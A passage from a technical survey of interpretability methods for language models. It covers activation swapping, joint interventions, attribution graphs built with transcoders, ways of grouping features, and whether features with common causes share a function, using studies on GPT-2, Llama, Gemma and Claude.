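Even exact swaps can miss causes if researchers make them one at a time. Suppose two heads, $a$ and $b$, are both at 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrasting input. If either is enough for the right answer, the score might be $\max(a, b)$. Replacing one head's clean value with its contrasting value then changes nothing, because the other head is still at 1, so neither looks like a cause. If the model needs both, the score might be $\min(a, b)$. Restoring one head's clean value in the contrasting run then changes nothing, and again both heads seem irrelevant. Wang and colleagues found an example of the first case in GPT-2, where backup heads copy the name only when the usual heads are ablated.

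Vig and colleagues compared swapping activations one at a time with swapping them together in GPT-2. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the joint effect. For individual numbers in the residual stream, the separate effects in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, while swapping them all together had an effect of 112.3.

Some of this gap probably comes from the score, which is a ratio. If ten components each raise the ratio of "he" to "she" by 50%, whatever the others do, each has an effect of 0.5, and the effects sum to 5. Together, though, they multiply the ratio by $1.5^{10}$, about 58, for an effect of 57. Measured in logits, the ten effects would add up to the joint effect. A researcher should therefore check whether an apparent interaction remains when the score is a logit difference.

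Testing joint effects directly is difficult because there are so many possible sets. There are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose 14 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The multi-component method of Yan and colleagues makes the search manageable with soft interventions, which replace a component's output only partly. Each component $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\, h'_i,$$

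where $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component computes from its current input and $h'_i$ is its output on the contrasting input. At 0 there is no swap, at 1 a complete one, and at 0.3 a blend with 30% of the contrasting output. Because the score now changes gradually with every $m_i$, the algorithm can adjust all of them at once by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i),$$

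where $\ell(m)$ is the average effect of the intervention. The first term falls as the effect grows, and it prevents very large effects from destabilising the search. The second penalises large sets. The third is zero when $m_i$ is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, so it pushes each component towards a clear decision. All the $m_i$ start at 0.5, and the penalties increase gradually so that the algorithm does not settle too early. It selects the components whose $m_i$ exceeds 0.5 and stops once the set is small enough.

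Yan and colleagues compared their joint method with picking the components that have the largest individual effects, and with a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever component helps most. On one test of gender bias, using a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the joint method reached an effect of 0.394, compared with 0.378 for the individually strongest heads and 0.406 for the greedy search. It took about 5 minutes, while the individual ranking took 8 minutes and the greedy search nearly 17 hours. The joint method's advantage over individual ranking was larger in some newer models. On another bias test, in Llama-3.2-1B, the individually strongest 10% of heads had an effect of 0.450, but the strongest 40% had an effect of only 0.366. The joint method's effect rose from 0.366 with 10% of heads to 2.449 with 40%.

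When up to 5% of the MLP outputs in GPT-2 medium were swapped, the individually strongest had an effect of 103, while the jointly chosen set had an effect of 68 million. On the same collection of sentences, Vig and colleagues measured a total effect of only about 116 for changing the word itself, for example from "nurse" to "man". The chosen set therefore moves the ratio more than half a million times as far as a real change of input does. Yan and colleagues report that about half of all components raise the score and half lower it, so a search for the largest effect can swap those that raise it and leave out those that would normally counteract them. This puts the network into a state that no ordinary sentence would produce. The method is good at finding components that can together change the model's behaviour, but the first premise requires components that drive it in normal use, and these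 need not be the same.

### What the contrast and the score fix in advance

Tracing can only find causes of the difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs. If a neuron has the same activation on both, swapping it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Neurons that represent the last digit differ between "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", but a neuron that represents the task as addition might not, and tracing would then give it a score of zero.

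Different contrasts can therefore pick out different parts of the same computation. One dataset used by Yan and colleagues contains prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". One contrasting version changes 5 to 4, and another changes the plus sign to a minus. The algorithm has to find components that change the answer when their activations come from the first version but not when they come from the second. Those components carry the numbers but not the operation. With only the first contrast, a researcher could not tell whether they also carry the operation.

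Wang and colleagues faced the same issue when they replaced activations with averages. An average removes what varies among the inputs and keeps what they have in common. Their original sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs for the task. They instead averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names. These averages still preserved the grammar and the fact that a head outputs some name. The noise that Meng and colleagues added is a much broader contrast, since it disrupts everything the model knows about the subject at once.

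The choice of score also affects which components the swaps identify. If a swap lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2 each, their difference stays the same, even though the model has become less likely to produce either name. Using the logit difference as the score would therefore miss a head that makes the model expect some name. Using the probability of "Mary" could reveal that head, but it would also pick up components unrelated to choosing between the two names.

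These choices can make a network look more modular than it is. Suppose that grammar and arithmetic both depend on a large set of neurons that encode the type of text. If every grammar contrast changes only the number of the subject and every arithmetic contrast changes only a digit, these neurons have the same activations for both inputs in each pair, so swapping them does not reveal the shared cause. Han and colleagues obtained similar results when they set the selected neurons to zero or to their averages, so their findings do not depend entirely on the type of ablation. But they had selected those neurons using narrow contrasts. A stronger test would add contrasts that change the task, such as a sum paired with an ordinary sentence of the same length, and check whether the grammar and arithmetic neurons remain separate.

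## Tracing causes between features and grouping them

Swapping activations shows which heads or neurons affect a model's answer. To argue for modules, researchers also need to know the causes of individual features, so they can tell which features share causes. Since 2025 they have mostly looked for these causes with attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature drives later features and the output on a single input.

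*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a free software library for this kind of tracing, describes a slightly earlier kind of circuit made of features, known as a sparse feature circuit. Researchers took features from sparse autoencoders at many layers and weighted each one by the change in the model's performance when they set that feature to zero. They weighted each connection by the direct effect of one feature on the next. However, sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in the network without explaining how the network computed them. An entire MLP layer may lie between two sets of features, and its nonlinear neurons make the effect of one feature depend on which others are active.

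### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by using transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, by way of a long list of features of which only a few are active, so it can stand in for the layer. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

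$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains the directions that features detect, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ the directions they write. JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

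where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher chooses. Since tanh levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active features.

A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature write to many layers because models often repeat the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it can hide real structure. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph did not. Such mutual reinforcement between two groups of features would count against calling them modules.

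### A replacement model for one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt, record how far each transcoder prediction is from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but it does so by construction, so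 the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Testing that requires changing something in both models and comparing the results.

Freezing these parts makes the influence of one feature on another linear. A feature's input, before the threshold, is a sum of separate contributions from earlier parts. The contribution from source $s$ to target $t$ is the edge weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_\ell\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

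Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $J_\ell$ describes how a signal written at layer $\ell$ reaches the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is large if the source's signal arrives pointing in the direction that the target detects. Unlike gradient estimates of a swap, these weights are exact for the replacement model, though not necessarily for the original network.

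### A two-step question in numbers

Suppose the graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" had only three features, "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", with the following invented edge weights. Error terms have no inputs of their own.

| Target | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | token "Dallas" 4, error 1 | 5 |
| "say a capital" | token "capital" 3 | 3 |
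| "say Austin" | "Texas" 3, "say a capital" 1.5, error 0.5 | 5 |
| output "Austin" | "say Austin" 4, "Texas" 1 | 5 |

"Texas" has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to "say Austin", so this edge is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. To find out how much "Texas" matters for the answer, the researcher divides each contribution by its target's total and follows all the paths. "Texas" provides 0.2 of the output's input directly. It also provides 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", which provides 0.8 of the output's, so its influence is

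$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68.$$

The feature "say a capital" has an influence of $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, and the token "Dallas" has an influence of $0.68 \times 0.8 = 0.544$. In a large graph, a matrix $M$ holds these shares, which are computed from absolute values because some edges are negative. The sum $M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$ then adds up the influence along paths of every length.

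The two error terms together have an influence of 0.216. The remaining 0.784, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score, traces back to the words of the prompt. Their completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that comes from something other than errors, giving more weight to influential nodes. In the example it is 0.92.

Real graphs can have millions of edges, so the researcher prunes them. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then removes weak edges in a similar way. In the example, this would keep "say Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" but delete the branch that starts from "capital", even though the question makes no sense without it. Pruning does less damage in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it can still remove a weak cause that two groups share.

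Pruning also makes graphs look more modular. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and so about a hundredth of the possible connections, but only a five-hundredth of the actual connections. The share of possible connections that are present therefore falls about fivefold, so the unpruned graph is better for counting connections between two groups.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the edges by ablating features in the original 18-layer model on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features affect which, but a missing edge does not rule out a connection.

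### Groups made by hand

Even after pruning, many features seem to do nearly the same thing, so researchers merge them into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked their model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter mattered, and all three features drove the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one.

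The researchers had no fixed rule for grouping features. They grouped features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs, or have similar connections, depending on which mechanism they wanted to illustrate. One group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Clustering algorithms did not reproduce all the groupings they wanted. A group made this way is a hypothesis about one prompt, and the evidence for it has to come from interventions.

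The clearest evidence of modular organisation comes from how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the approximate size of the answer. When they inhibited the features for the final 6 of 36, the later features on the last-digit path weakened while the size paths stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Inhibiting the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the size paths and spared the last digit. This is a double dissociation between two parts of a single calculation. However, the researchers froze the attention patterns during these interventions, so damage to one path could not affect the other by changing where the attention heads read from.

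### Groups made from descriptions

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. GPT-5 mini first wrote a short description of each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into groups, assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups that seemed redundant or irrelevant. Processing a small graph cost about five cents.

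On 100 questions of the Dallas type, the procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. It missed the relevant features twice, and once the pruned graph contained none. GPT-5 mini was also given the question and the model's top predictions, so it could have inferred which state to look for. But the groups do affect the answer, because suppressing them made the correct capital less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely.

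This method groups features by meaning. GPT-5 mini received no information about the features' connections, layers or positions, so it would group three "Texas" features together even if they had entirely different causes. These groups cannot by themselves show that the causes are modular. They can serve as a starting point if the researcher then measures whether connections are denser within the groups than between them.

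Patel and colleagues found a related weakness using about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a digit or symbol in the prompt, or after the output of a number. Yet the groups scored well on a standard interpretability test. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked the feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues concluded that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

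On other prompts, automated groups of about the same size as human-made ones scored 81% to 83% on this test, while the human-made groups scored 67%. The comparison is biased towards the automated method, because the test uses the same kind of descriptions that the method used to form its groups. When the language model instead had to recognise the texts that activate a group, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

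### Groups made from responses to new prompts

A feature's activity on one prompt can be ambiguous. In the Dallas question, one feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to the final "is". Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, had a language model write a few related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and recorded the feature's response to each. It responded to "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so they labelled it "Say (capital)" rather than treating it as a detector of "is".

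Fixed rules sort the features into groups based on these responses. A feature that always peaks on the same content word is named after that word. A feature in a late enough layer that peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" is named after the nearby content word it seems to promote. Features with the same role and name form a group. For the Dallas question, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A version made by hand used 21 features in five groups, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

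The rules group features by activation, and the causal evidence comes from a separate test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state, its city and its capital, and amplified those for another. This changed the model's answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. The rate was 0.7% with random features from the same layers, and 4.2% with equally influential features chosen without regard to their labels. The success rate was 78% for book authors but only 19% for painters. These rates are upper estimates because, for each pair, the researchers counted the best of several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, although they also searched over strengths for the controls.

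These tests let attention change, which makes them stronger than interventions that freeze it. They show that the groups affect the answer in the way expected from their labels. But a group that passes could also be essential for other tasks, and two groups that pass could share most of their causes.

### Groups made from causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by what drives them and what they drive. For every prompt, each neuron gets two profiles. One lists how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation, and the other how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. If $p_c$ is the similarity between two neurons' causes on prompt $c$, and $q_c$ the similarity between their effects, their overall similarity is

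$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\, p_c\, q_c}{p_c + q_c},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both neurons matter and negative similarities count as zero. Two neurons with similar causes ($p = 0.9$) and different effects ($q = 0.1$) score only 0.18, although the plain average would be 0.5. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into a number of groups that the researcher chooses.

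This comes closest to the method that the argument for modules requires, and it combines evidence from many prompts. But the profiles trace causes back to words, not to the neurons in between, so two neurons can have the same profile even if the same words affect them through different neurons. The groups also cannot be used to test whether features with common causes share a function, because the formula already selects for similar effects.

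For questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 64 groups. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, so without that group the model often seems to choose the wrong state. Ablating a group for the names of capitals made the model stop at the state and answer "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. These results are what one would expect if different neurons identified the state and recalled its capital.

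The groups are not sharply separated, though. Arora and colleagues measured their separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if members are much more similar to their own group than to the nearest other one, and near 0 if they are about equally similar to both. The score was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16, and no variant of the method exceeded 0.27. Noise in the profiles could partly explain the low scores. But a clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the network has any, so low scores are a reason to doubt that these groups are distinct modules.

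### Comparing prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and even simple features that are active on that prompt may not be active on the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so any group called "say 'during'" has different members on different prompts.

They also tried to describe connections that hold for every prompt. Along the residual stream, the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is the same for all inputs. Many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, however, and so have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescaled each weight by how strongly the two features are active at the same time:

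$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

This made more of the connections interpretable, but it omits connections through attention. It also underestimates inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is almost never active at the same time, so the weight between them shrinks towards zero.

An unreviewed forum post instead compared the shapes of 99 published attribution graphs, for tasks including arithmetic, code and factual recall, by counting every pattern of connections among three nodes. In all 99, the pattern in which A drives C both directly and through B, as "Texas" does in the worked example, was more common than in randomly rewired graphs. The mix of patterns was also similar for every type of task. The result is preliminary and does not bear directly on modules, since two completely separate modules could both be full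 of such triangles. Features at the same word are also probably more likely to connect to each other, which would produce many triangles without any special design.

### Causes that the graphs leave out

Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". If the same features determined where the heads for grammar and the heads for arithmetic attended, the graph would not show those features as a common cause of both groups.

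Error terms can also hide a common cause, because the graph does not show what produces them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware that used scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not identify what triggered the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that would make the model decline to answer, and a graph of active features does not show this suppression.

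Researchers have begun to work on attention. According to Hanna and colleagues, Harish Kamath and others added sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream in 2025. Arora and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Wentao Shu and others for "complete replacement models", which are meant to supply the missing account of attention. For claims about modules, the important test of these methods is whether groups that look separate when attention is frozen stay separate once the graph includes the causes of attention.

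## Whether features with common causes share a function

Even a complete record of what drives each feature does not show what the feature is for. For example, a network might have two inputs, the numbers A and B, and four hidden units. Units 1 and 2 both copy A, and units 3 and 4 both copy B. Output X adds units 1 and 3 to compute A + B, and output Y subtracts unit 4 from unit 2 to compute A − B. Grouping the units by their causes pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but grouping them by their effects pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

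If A is 5 and B is 3, the sum is 8 and the difference is 2. Setting units 1 and 2 to zero changes these outputs to 3 and −3, so damaging a group with common causes disrupts both calculations. Setting units 1 and 3 to zero eliminates the sum but leaves the difference at 2, while setting units 2 and 4 to zero eliminates the difference but leaves the sum at 8. If the functions are addition and subtraction, only the groups with common effects show a double dissociation.

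The groups with common causes would pass a different test, since removing units 1 and 2 removes all the network's information about A and none of its information about B. These groups are therefore modules if their functions are "carry A" and "carry B". So the third premise is true almost by definition if a feature's function is what it responds to, and is a substantive claim only if its function is what it does for the rest of the network.

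### Four measures of similarity

Lange and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of grouping agree in trained networks. They scored the similarity of every pair of units in a layer in four ways. Two of their measures are upstream, meaning that they compare how the input drives the units:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|, \qquad S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_p \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|.$$

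Here $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on the $k$-th of $K$ inputs, $\bar h_i$ is its average, and $p$ indexes the numbers that make up one input, such as the pixels of an image. The covariance $S^{\text{cov}}$ is high if the two activations rise and fall together across the dataset, or if one reliably rises when the other falls. The input sensitivity $S^{\text{in}}$ is high if small changes to the same pixels affect both activations.

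The other two measures are downstream and compare what the units do to the network's results:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_q \frac{\partial y_q}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_q}{\partial h_j}\right|, \qquad S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|.$$

The output sensitivity $S^{\text{out}}$ is high if both units change the same outputs $y_q$. In the last formula, $L$ is the loss, the error that training minimises. The second derivative measures how much the effect of unit $i$ on the loss depends on unit $j$. This measure follows Hod Lipson's 2007 argument that a part is less modular the more its effect on the system depends on elements outside it.

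In the four-unit network, let A and B vary independently with a variance of 1, and let the loss be half the squared error of the outputs. Both upstream measures are then 1 for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), both downstream measures are 1 for (1, 3) and (2, 4), and all other values are 0. The best division has a Q of 0.5 in either case, the maximum for two groups. But when the downstream groups are scored with the upstream similarities, Q is −0.5, the lowest possible value.

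Lange and colleagues also used a rescaled version of each measure, dividing $S_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, so that a few highly variable units could not dominate the result. This gave them eight measures in all.

### Groups in 249 small networks

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, nine for each of 30 settings of regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely). Each network has 784 input pixels, two fully connected hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs. They discarded 21 networks that classified fewer than 80% of new digits correctly. For each hidden layer and each measure of similarity, an algorithm then searched for the division with the highest Q.

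Dropout, a form of regularisation, switches off a random share of the units at every training step, in this case between 5% and 70%. It raised Q more than penalties on large weights did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, so the higher scores came from a sharper contrast between similarities within groups and across them.

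Their explanation is that dropout turns units into near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can replace another that is off. They add that this has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module. Copies share both causes and effects, so they satisfy the third premise, but they show only that the network has stored the same thing several times. A researcher who finds tight groups should therefore check whether the members contribute differently to a joint task.

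Lange and colleagues then compared the groups that different measures produced in the same layer of the same network. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, with high scores when one grouping predicted the other well. Upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did downstream measures, but upstream and downstream groups agreed little. Because each comparison held the network and layer fixed, the difference can come only from the choice of measure.

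They also ran the analysis on 500 untrained networks. When the weights are random, a unit's incoming weights are unrelated to its outgoing ones, so there is no reason to expect units with common causes to have common effects. Training narrowed the gap only slightly, so we cannot assume that learning makes the third premise true.

Some details depended on how Lange and colleagues trained the networks. With weak regularisation, even the upstream measures rarely agreed with each other. With a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the upstream groups agreed moderately well with those from the unrescaled downstream measures. Such a penalty may leave each unit with fewer connections, and so with a more definite role.

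It is unclear how far this result applies to language models. The networks had only 128 hidden units each, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution. If a layer has no clear modules, the algorithm may still return a weak division, and two weak divisions can easily differ. The study also grouped individual neurons, and grouping directions in activation space might produce better agreement. Lange and colleagues expect the mismatch to be robust, but they left larger networks and more structured data to future work.

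The data that Arora and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1 8B would allow a version of the test in a large model. They clustered neurons by causes and effects combined. Clustering the neurons once by causes and once by effects would show how closely the two groupings match, and whether the published groups are poorly separated because causes and effects group the neurons differently.

Research on disentangled representations supports the same conclusion as the results from the small networks. In these representations, different properties of the world, such as an object's colour and position, drive different units or directions. Lange and colleagues cite studies showing that this separation of causes does not necessarily improve a network's performance or help it with new tasks.

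### Causes that the data pair

Features can also appear to share causes when their separate causes are correlated in the dataset. Suppose A and B in the four-unit network have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance between units 1 and 3 is then 0.9, almost as high as the 1 between units 1 and 2, although A has no influence on unit 3. The division into {1, 2} and {3, 4} now has a Q of about −0.14, so the algorithm puts all four units in one group. With hundreds of units of each kind, Q would be slightly positive, about 0.03. Input sensitivity avoids this mistake because it measures the effect of changing A while B stays the same.

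The dataset seems to have shaped the groups in the digit networks too. Lange and colleagues usually found between two and six groups per layer, and about as many in untrained networks. They conclude that the number of groups reflects MNIST more than anything the networks learned. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit tend to be dark together, so even units with random weights will respond alike to some extent.

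Researchers who trace causes by intervention change an activation and measure the result, which avoids the simplest form of this error. But they can reintroduce the error through their choice of contrast. Recipes, for example, pair quantities with commands, as in "Add 200 g of flour". If a researcher contrasts recipes with news reports, the features for quantities and for commands will both change, and the same swapped activations may appear to drive both. A contrast between "Add 200 g" and "Add 300 g" would change only the quantity.

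The problem is harder when the network has learned to use the pairing. A neuron that detects recipes could raise the activations of both sets of features, because recipes in the training data were good evidence that quantities and commands would follow. Swapping that neuron's activation would change both sets, so tracing would correctly identify a common cause. But one set helps the model predict numbers and units and the other helps it predict verbs, so a group containing both would correspond to a type of text rather than a single operation.

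The researcher can detect this with inputs that break the pairing, such as a laboratory report full of quantities or a list of orders without any. If the two sets of features have separate causes on these inputs, the recipe neuron was only one influence among several. The tests may still reveal a shared mechanism, because correlated data can change how a network is organised as well as how it appears, as happened in Béna and Goodman's two-part networks.

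### One cause with many uses

If many circuits read the same representation, the features in those circuits will share a cause without sharing a function. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe such representations in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later in the text.

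For each layer $\ell$, they computed how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and all later positions, and averaged over 1,000 passages of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. The J-space contains the activations that can be built from a few of these vectors, typically up to 25. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

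In one experiment, the researchers swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction while the model completed sentences about France. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the intended answer the model's first choice, and 101 did so at double strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none for numbers.

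The failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that the method does not capture. The result for countries, though, is a clear exception to the third premise, because the features that lead to "Beijing" and those that lead to "Chinese" share a cause, but the model uses them to answer different questions.

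A shared cause of this kind does not rule out modules either. The circuits for capitals and for languages could be separate parts that both read the country from the residual stream. To test this, a researcher would have to damage each circuit downstream of the "France" direction and check whether the other still works. Grouping features by all their causes would hide this division, because the country would be among the causes in every group.

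The model can also use the same information in two ways, and an intervention can change one without changing the other. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it must track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length of the line, but it did not change where the model broke the line when continuing the text. They found the same difference across 11 passages.

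The line's length is an upstream cause of both the length the model reports and the position of the line break, but changing its representation in the J-space affects only the reported length. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that moves the line break without changing the reported length. Without that, the result shows that the model can break lines without using these directions, but not that separate circuits perform the two tasks.

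In a related test, the researchers recorded the model's activations after requests such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and split each activation pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and used one part or the other to swap in a different item. With both swaps scaled to the same size, the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Both parts came from the same prompts, so someone who knew only their common origin would not have predicted this difference.

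### How widely the model reads these directions

These experiments cover selected questions, but Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model's weights to see whether its components generally respond more to J-lens vectors than to other directions. They fed individual directions into the next MLP layer and divided the size of its output by the size for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio was near 1 in the first third of the model, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. For the directions that single neurons write, it stayed near 1 throughout.

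A large response could still come from a few neurons that all do the same thing, so the researchers also counted connections to individual neurons in an appendix. They sorted sparse autoencoder features into six equal sets by how closely each feature aligns with a few J-lens vectors. They then found the feature that best matches each neuron's input weights. If alignment made no difference, each set would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early middle layers, the most closely aligned set contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned set for 6%.

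A second count compared J-lens vectors with an equal number of directions taken from neurons in the adjacent layer, so chance would be 50%. J-lens vectors were the best match for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60% to 65% in the middle layers. Neurons' input connections to these vectors were strongest early in the middle layers, and their output connections were strongest later.

Part of this pattern may follow from how the researchers chose the directions. A J-lens vector is defined as the direction that most efficiently raises the average logit of some token, so later layers have to respond to it in some way. The counts show that this response involves many neurons, but not how many different functions those neurons serve. The weights also describe only possible influence.

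Gurnee and colleagues searched for attention heads whose weights amplify J-lens vectors and copy each one without turning it into another. They selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers and called them broadcast heads. They found no comparably distinct set when they ran the same search for other kinds of direction, including randomly rotated J-lens vectors.

They then set the output of the broadcast heads to zero and measured how many of the 25 tokens with the most prominent J-lens vectors at each position stayed in the top 25. In the most affected layers, 67% did, compared with 86% when the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The broadcast heads therefore do more than typical heads to maintain the shared content, but most of that content survives without them, so it must have other sources as well.

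Removing the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The effect was much larger on a task that requires information to travel from one position to another. In this task, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations while it read a prompt and asked it which concept it had detected. Removing the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

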